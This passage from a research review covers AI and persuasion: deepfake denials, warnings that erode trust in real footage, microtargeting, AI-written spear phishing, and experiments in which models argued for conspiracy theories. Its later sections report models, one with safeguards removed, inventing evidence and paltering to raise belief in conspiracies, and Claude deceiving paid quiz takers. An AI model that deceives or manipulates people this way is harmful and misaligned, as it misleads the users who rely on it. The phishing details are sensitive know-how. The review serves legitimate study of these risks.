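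Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the report and got no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim that the story was fake. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable in these text experiments, whereas Rini had expected opinion about a disputed recording to split along party lines.

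The claims failed to raise support against video evidence in three of four tests. The exception was in November 2022, when the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same version had no clear effect in February 2021. Growing awareness of deepfakes could explain the change, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the later experiment also ran just after an election and recruited people through a different company, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

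The video result may no longer hold, because Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data before most people had seen a convincing generated video. Viewers now have much more reason to think a clip could be fake. If they come to think video is no harder to fake than text, politicians should gain about as much from denying a video as from denying a written report.

How much of the liar's dividend comes from fakes is also uncertain. Innocent people usually protest, so silence looks like guilt, and almost any denial should do better than saying nothing. One of the five experiments, which used only written reports, therefore compared the claim that a story was fake with a plain denial and an apology. Calling the story fake produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues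 acknowledge that this could mean liars gain no more today than they did in the past. Alternatively, the spread of fakes may have made plain denials more believable too.

The denials may have worked partly by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of those who were shown no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a claim that it was fake. Earlier experiments found no such effect, but their questions were less clear.

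People who read a denial calling a story fake trusted the media in general about as much as people who saw no response to it. They trusted the media less than people who read an apology did, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. These results concern a single denial, though, and are little evidence of what years of denials would do.

### Warnings and uncertainty

Warnings about deepfakes can also make people reject genuine footage. Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,396 people a clip in which an actor playing a politician said doctors should try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half the participants saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. About half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

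The warning made people more inclined to call the clip a deepfake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when it was fake and by 0.73 points when it was real. Participants could not tell the fake clip from the real one with or without the warning.

A second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew which party he belonged to. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

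Some of this doubt may have been reasonable. A notice directly above a clip looks like a comment on that clip, even if it only states that deepfakes exist. Romney's promise was also surprising for a Republican, which is why the researchers chose it, and under Bayes' rule surprising claims warrant the most extra doubt. A news story about deepfakes read a week earlier might have much less effect, and the experiments did not measure how long the suspicion lasts. Still, the participants were left with a less accurate picture of a real politician. Ternovski and colleagues point out that general warnings about fake news also reduce belief in true headlines, and some literacy lessons and AI labels may have the same side effect.

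People can also become unsure after watching a deepfake without any warning. In an earlier British experiment, which Ternovski and colleagues cite, 2,005 people watched a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the full version, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. The rest saw one of two shorter clips without the reveal. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, between 35% and 37% of those who saw a shorter clip answered "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version. Only about 16% overall thought he had used it, and this share hardly varied between versions.

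The researchers concluded that this uncertainty reduces trust in news on social media, and unsure viewers did report less trust. But the deepfake's effect on trust through uncertainty was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. A statistically insignificant effect in the other direction offset part of this, leaving a total difference of about 0.01 points. The experiment is good evidence that an unexplained deepfake leaves more people unsure about its subject, but poor evidence that one deepfake makes people distrust news in general.

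The rise in false alarms (real clips judged to be fake) in Müller and Choong's listening game suggests that suspicion may also be growing without warnings from experimenters. But distrusting a clip in a game about spotting fakes is very different from distrusting the news.

### Does doubt destroy trust or redirect it?

People who trust online content less could give up on news or turn to sources that still seem reliable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all subscribers, took one of two short quizzes. In one, readers saw three pairs of news pictures and had to pick the AI-generated picture in each pair. In the comparison quiz, they saw similar pictures, all genuine, and had to say where each was taken.

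The AI quiz was extremely hard, and readers got only 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Only 207 of roughly 8,500 readers answered all three questions correctly. Readers who took the quiz were more concerned about misinformation afterwards, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and reported less trust in news outlets and platforms, including the newspaper itself. The fall in trust was small. Campante and colleagues put it at 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 version of their paper and at 0.05 in a July 2026 presentation. Trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 points from about 2.9, on a scale with a maximum of 3.

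Yet over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often than the comparison group, a difference that faded over about three weeks. Five months later, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the comparison group. Among the 6,158 readers in this analysis, the difference was fewer than 40 cancellations. This is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

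Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but do less harm to an outlet that can check what it publishes. In the Bayes example, suppose the chance of a false video rises from 1% to 2% for a careful newspaper and from 1% to 10% for an anonymous account. A viewer's belief should then fall from 93% to 86% for the newspaper and from 93% to 56% for the account. The newspaper still becomes more valuable, because the account's reliability has fallen further. On this view, people can trust a newspaper less and use it more, and a survey that asked only about trust would miss the increase in use.

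The browsing data give this explanation some support. Visits to political and economic articles rose among readers who had shown less interest in politics, but visits to sports articles did not. Readers did not click on more articles about AI, so curiosity about AI was probably not the cause. But the researchers tracked only the newspaper's own pages, so they could not see whether people spent less time with worse sources. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, which profits if doubt leads people to read it more.

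Even the readers' concern may have been temporary. A survey of a different, smaller sample in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation, and none in trust in the newspaper.

The experiment is most informative about people who already trusted an outlet. Frequent readers accounted for most of the extra visits. Light readers, who came to the site about once every three days, showed no increase, but they visited too seldom for the study to have detected a 2.5% rise. People who trust no outlet may be more tempted to give up. Harris cites the philosopher Sven Bernecker, who recommends a version of this called "news abstinence", which means consuming less news and avoiding some sources and topics altogether.

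## How much does tailoring a message to one person add?

Doubting recordings does little to protect people against a persuasive argument, and AI has made it easy to tailor an argument to each recipient. How much tailoring adds depends on the kind. Microtargeting uses stored data about the recipient. In a conversation, the AI responds to the reasons and doubts the person has just given. In impersonation, the sender poses as someone the recipient knows, as in the call to Del Mastro.

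Using stored personal data to tailor a political argument, known as microtargeting, seems so far to add very little to its effect. Conversation adds more, though perhaps not because the replies are tailored to the person. Personal details matter most when they make a fraudulent message look genuine. Researchers can study microtargeting and conversation openly, by paying volunteers and measuring how far their opinions move. Impersonation works only if people are deceived, so the evidence on it comes mostly from listening tests and from simulated attacks in which researchers count clicks.

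### Messages written from stored data

The early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles, sometimes from a single short prompt that named the trait. Across four studies with 1,788 people, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones, for both consumer products and climate appeals. Also in 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts found little gain from microtargeting political messages, according to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*.

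The best-known evidence that personal data aids persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher, which would turn an even contest into one that GPT-4 won about 64% of the time. Because the comparison was with human debaters, the 81.2% combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) instead quotes the figure as the gain over a persuader that lacked personal data.

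Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the effect of using personal data. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views, on immigration in one experiment and on school teaching in the other. Some of the 3,681 Americans read a generic message, and others read a microtargeted one that GPT-4 had written using their answers to earlier questions. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued with them directly or asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change. Most of these treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points (pp), and neither microtargeting nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

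A much larger project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found a small effect. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 AI models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, they trained models on conversations labelled with such data, and they trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts about each person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. A study the size of Argyle and colleagues' would usually not detect an effect this small, so the two results are compatible.

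### Why the data add so little

Tailoring an argument can only help if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose argument A moves half of readers 9 points and argument B moves them 8, while the reverse is true for the other half. Sending everyone argument A would move opinion by 8.5 points on average. Perfect tailoring would raise this to 9, a gain of only half a point. These numbers are invented, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also conclude from their results that tailoring adds little. Their results fit theories in which people differ only slightly in what persuades them.

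Real tailoring is also far from perfect. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) pooled 41 studies of marketing that infers people's personalities from their online traces and matches messages to them. The traces predicted only about 5% of the variance in personality, and matched messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After adjustment for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of inferring and matching was close to zero.

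Predicting 5% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.22 between predicted and actual personality. If both follow bell curves, a marketer who uses the prediction to split people at the average into introverts and extraverts will put about 57% of them in the right group, compared with 50% by guessing. In the invented example, that accuracy would raise the average shift from 8.5 to only 8.57 points, so nearly all of the possible gain would be lost.

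*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, in which appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly matched appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study, where the writers were addressing their own demographic group. This probably made it easier to get the tone right.

This helps to explain the conflicting results, because tailoring looks better when researchers compare it with a badly matched message than with a good generic one. The choice of trait also matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which adverts matched to people's openness to experience improved their attitudes and intention to buy, while adverts matched to neuroticism did not.

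Results can also depend on whether researchers ask people about an advert or measure its effect on their behaviour, which is harder. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* reports a separate meta-analysis, by Yeo, Chu and Li, which found a small benefit from personalised advertising across 114 results. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three AI models to adapt adverts to four demographic groups and ran them live on Meta's platforms. The personalised adverts did not get significantly more engagement than the ordinary ones, and for some groups certain kinds of personalisation reduced it. Survey ratings of the adverts' appeal did not reliably match what people did when they saw them.

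The Meta result may partly reflect targeting that the platform does anyway. Meta's algorithm decides who sees each advert, and El Fraihi and colleagues found that personalised wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%. An ordinary advert on Meta is therefore already targeted to some degree, which leaves less for personalised wording to add.

### What conversation adds

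Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversations with a 200-word message that people read. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it by 3.6 pp more than that. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation added 2.9 pp. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

This seems to contradict Argyle and colleagues, who found no clear advantage for conversation. But their treatments lasted a few minutes at most, while the British conversations averaged nine. They also checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, to isolate the effect of taking part in a discussion. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the AI make more arguments, holding the arguments constant would remove most of its advantage.

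The British experiments give good reason to think it does work this way. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 percentage points compared with 8.3). Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use a canvassing technique based on listening and sharing experiences, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

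Training mattered even more than instructions, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. One method used over 56,000 earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp that open models achieved without it. The added 2.3 pp was over five times the average gain from personal data.

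The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a short conversation may run out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to supply it.

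Combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

If volume matters more than tailoring, AI should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,923 people, who talked by text to an AI or a human persuader without being told which. In the political opinion experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy issues. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included crowd workers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.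 The debaters chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The researchers measured the shifts against a chat about a neutral topic. They calculated AI's lead over coached debaters within a single experiment and its other leads from pooled data.

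For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness appeared to improve by 1 percentage point, but this could easily be due to chance.

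The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, give or take about 1.7, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The slowed AI could still answer whatever the listener had just said, and its conversations lasted about as many turns as before. So its ability to respond to the individual can't explain the lead it lost. The human results suggest the same thing. Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than those led by facts.

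The number of claims is the best available explanation, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But the experiment does not isolate its effect, because slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its replies at once. Receiving a lot of text instantly may also give people less time to think of objections.

The experiment also doesn't show that answering the individual is worthless. The slowed AI and the coached debaters both did this and still moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points. To measure how much tailoring contributed, researchers could give some listeners replies of the same length and content that the AI had written for someone else.

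Listeners were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe depends on noticing that a claim conflicts with something one already believes, and a listener who knows little about the topic may hold no belief that conflicts with a false statistic.

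AI also did better than human canvassers at raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded within months. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

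The conditions also favoured the AI. The listeners were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, far more attention than most campaigns get from a voter. The human persuaders were all strangers to them. People may be more open to a message from someone they know and trust, and a persuader can exploit that trust by impersonating such a person.

### Posing as someone the recipient knows

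*The Voiceprint Fallacy* notes that a short recording is now enough to clone a voice. Knowing the speaker does not reliably protect the listener. In an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as a fake in only 37% of cases. Many studies of voice clones report accuracy between 60% and 80%, but the clones differed between studies, so the gap doesn't show that familiarity makes detection harder. The 37% also covers only the fakes, so it doesn't measure how well participants could tell them from the professor's real voice.

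Such experiments measure whether people notice a cloned voice, not whether they do what the caller asks. No ethical experiment could put volunteers through a call like Del Mastro's, so nobody knows how much more likely people are to pay when a demand for money comes in a familiar voice.

Email is easier to test. Spear phishing means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular recipient, usually to get them to click on a link. It often combines stored data with impersonation, since personal details help the sender pass for a colleague or a familiar organisation. In a large field experiment, Czybik and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated attacks to about 7,700 people. They searched the web for each recipient's email address and had an AI model write a message from whatever they found. Phishing Tackle, a security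 company, lists the click rates:

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised automatically by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand, for 100 recipients | 24.2% |

Automatic personalisation therefore multiplied clicks by 2.4 or 2.7, depending on which generic email is used for comparison. Having AI write the email without personalising it brought no improvement. The research institute BIFOLD puts the cost of personalisation at about $0.03 per email. Personalising 100 emails would then cost $3 and produce about six extra clicks, at roughly $0.50 each.

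People still did much better than AI in this experiment, though they could not have written thousands of such emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) found no such gap. In that study, 54% of recipients clicked on emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. But the study split just 101 participants among four groups, so the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The study by Czybik and colleagues is much better evidence of how many people click.

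### Why personal details work better in fraud than in politics

Personal data more than doubled clicks on fraudulent emails but raised political persuasion by only about a twentieth. The two outcomes are very different, since clicking a link takes much less effort than changing one's mind about immigration. The data also serve different purposes. In a political message, they help the writer choose an argument, and a good generic argument works nearly as well. In a fraudulent email, they make the sender seem like an insider, because a stranger wouldn't normally know what project the recipient is working on or who else is on it. Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance predicts that this would work, because people check the source of a message as well as its content, and the personal details give false evidence about the source.

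For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of them, at four levels of detail. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace, the next level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the most detailed also used a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and increased by 28% the odds that people said they would click. Those odds roughly doubled between the simplest and most detailed emails.

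The participants knew that every email was a simulated attack, so these answers don't show how many people would click in a real inbox. Their explanations are more useful. Participants found an email believable when its details matched their daily work, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague or the request would normally have come through another channel. This limits what attackers can do with poor data. The automated tool that Heiding and colleagues built profiled its targets accurately in 88% of cases, so roughly one target in eight might have had a reason to be suspicious.

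*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern with emails that AI wrote using public social media data. Among 35 such emails, those that readers rated as more personalised also tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). People who treat personal knowledge as a sign of honesty are therefore relying on information that an attacker can often find online.

### An assistant that remembers

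Most of the persuasion experiments involve one conversation with a stranger. Someone who uses the same AI assistant for years will tell it far more than a campaign could learn from a database, and may come to trust it as they would a friend. Argyle and colleagues note that their results do not cover hard-to-obtain information or repeated contact. The effect of a single conversation fades, but frequent contact might also make up for that.

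The nearest test comes from Google DeepMind, which develops AI assistants. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the rest. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but by about the same amount in all three groups, so the change came from repeated use rather than personalisation.

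Memory may have had subtler effects. When the chatbot remembered people, the rate at which they revealed personal details rose faster. In a test on the last day, these people accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation did, but more of its plausible ones. That difference was small and was one of many outcomes the researchers examined, so it could be a fluke.

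Both personalised groups were at first less willing to take the chatbot's advice. The instructions to personalise are a more likely cause than people finding it intrusive for a machine to have too much information about them, because the chatbot with memory had no stored information about its users on the first day.

Akbulut and colleagues planned their study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, and participants used the chatbot for only five days. More importantly, the chatbot gave advice and wasn't arguing for a position. The results make it less likely that memory alone quickly makes people dependent on an assistant, but they can't show what would happen if the assistant used its memory to change someone's mind.

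Other studies cover parts of the question. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italians who each discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Participants rated how much each conversation had changed their views, and the researchers have published the data. But there was no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so the data can't show how much opinions would have changed anyway. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for two weeks as they used an AI companion with memory. They wrote less each day and rated its help slightly higher, perhaps because they no longer had to explain as much.

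Developers are working on persuasive agents with long memories. *MERIT* (2026) describes one designed to persuade the same user over several years. It records past conversations, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user negotiates. Testing such a system on real people would take years. Simulated users would be faster, but they can be misleading. In one experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, simulated users predicted that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people who used it behaved no differently from those who used an ordinary one.

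## Can AI talk people into falsehoods as easily as truths?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) sets out a hopeful argument that truth could have an advantage if AI persuades mainly by supplying evidence. On this view, true claims have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, so the better argument should win once anyone can produce arguments with almost no effort. But a persuader who is free to invent evidence can always say whatever sounds most convincing, and listeners can rarely check a claim mid-conversation.

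### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that AI can correct false beliefs comes from a 2024 study of people who believed conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had argued that these beliefs are hard to change with facts because they meet needs such as control or certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who share a theory may rely on different evidence.

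The 2,190 American participants each described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then responded to the participant's evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to it about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

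Two months later, belief had not detectably recovered. The effect would still have been 12.7 points if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. By contrast, the political conversations in the British experiments lost more than half of their effect within a month. Participants in the conspiracy study also became slightly less inclined to believe 15 other conspiracy theories, although this could mean that they had become warier of such theories rather than better at judging evidence.

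Later experiments suggest that the effect came mostly from the facts. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Costello and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that AI persuades mainly by delivering relevant facts. The effect also does not depend on people regarding a machine as neutral. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), a study of 955 participants, Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that it also occurred when people thought they were talking to a human.

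The method even worked on theories that were only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a language model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with people who either chatted about something else or read a fact sheet.

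### Arguing for the conspiracy

All of these conversations pushed people towards the truth, so they could not show whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than falsehoods. MIT Sloan, where some of the work was done, reported the researchers' warning that the technology might also convince people to believe conspiracies. The three researchers then joined a larger team to test this.

Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. This let them try to persuade similar people in both directions, a fairer test than comparing committed believers with committed sceptics. A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence on either side. An AI fact-checker later scored its claims. In the table, claims that scored below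 40 out of 100 count as false.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
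| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The difference between its effects when arguing for and against the theory was small enough to be chance. The standard version, tested on 814 people, was about equally persuasive in both directions. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, so OpenAI's safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this use.

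The AI shifted beliefs towards truth and falsehood equally on average, but large shifts were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion made many people slightly more inclined to believe the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it altogether.

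Participants preferred the version that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking version, and said that it gave them more new information and was more collaborative. They thought the two versions were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. Participants may have preferred the misleading version in part because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, which the debunking version had to contradict. The standard model produced similar ratings. According to one sentence in the paper, the debunking version was rated higher when all four experiments were pooled, but this contradicts the abstract and these separate results.

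### Undoing the damage

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone whom the AI had tried to mislead. Participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the AI tried to mislead them. With the standard model, it ended 3.2 points below that level.

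One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Few participants changed their minds this much, but the case shows that someone can be nearly certain of a belief and still change their mind.

Some of the damage can also be prevented. In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whichever side it argued. This cut the effect of promotion by almost two-thirds, from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before, so the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

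The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, and the averages imply that it rose by about 8 points in the others. The model's failure to promote the theory therefore accounts for a little under half of the reduction, and weaker persuasion when it did promote the theory accounts for the rest.

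Those 8 points came mostly from true claims. Even without the instruction, most of what GPT-4o told people in support of a conspiracy theory was accurate, and the most accurate quarter of these conversations still raised belief by about 11 points. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a persuader could make an assassination look like a plot by citing genuine secret files, real disagreements between witnesses and a real history of covert operations, while leaving out the evidence for a lone gunman. A listener who checked every claim would find no errors, and would need to know the subject to notice what was missing.

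The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested newer models with their standard safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theory when told to. They raised belief in it more than GPT-4o had, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation, so their arguments weren't necessarily better. Claude had the lowest proportion of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier finding that invented facts add nothing to persuasion.

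GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations when told to do so, and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but the results for the other three models show that companies were not reliably building in such resistance.

Truth also had a clear advantage in what people in this experiment were willing to say publicly. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points,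 though this rise could be due to chance. People may hesitate to repeat publicly something they only half believe, because being wrong could damage their reputation. But nobody posted anything, so the size of the gap in real life is unknown.

### A quiz with money at stake

People lose nothing by changing a belief rating, but in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers. The quiz had ten questions with two options each. Some people took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

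| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at steering people towards both right and wrong answers. Its honest advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1, but people working alone already got 70.2% of answers right, so there were far more right answers to change than wrong ones. Honest advice reduced errors by about 41%, while deceptive advice reduced correct answers by about 22%. By that measure, Claude was more persuasive when it was honest, perhaps because people were surer of the answers they knew.

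A follow-up experiment with a second model, DeepSeek v3, only partly repeated the result. DeepSeek was better than humans at deception, where people went along with it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans. It was not clearly more persuasive overall or when it argued for the right answer. The human figures came from the first experiment, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers could have affected the comparison.

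Quiz takers became somewhat warier of the AI. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people increasingly resisted its wrong answers. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's success rate with that person fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, whereas human persuaders did not lose credibility in this way.

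### What the listener already knows

Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) help to explain when truth has an advantage. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone's answer, the effect of being right depended on how confident that person had been. The AI was about equally persuasive whether right or wrong among people who were 50% confident, but about 17 percentage points more successful when right among those who were 90% confident.

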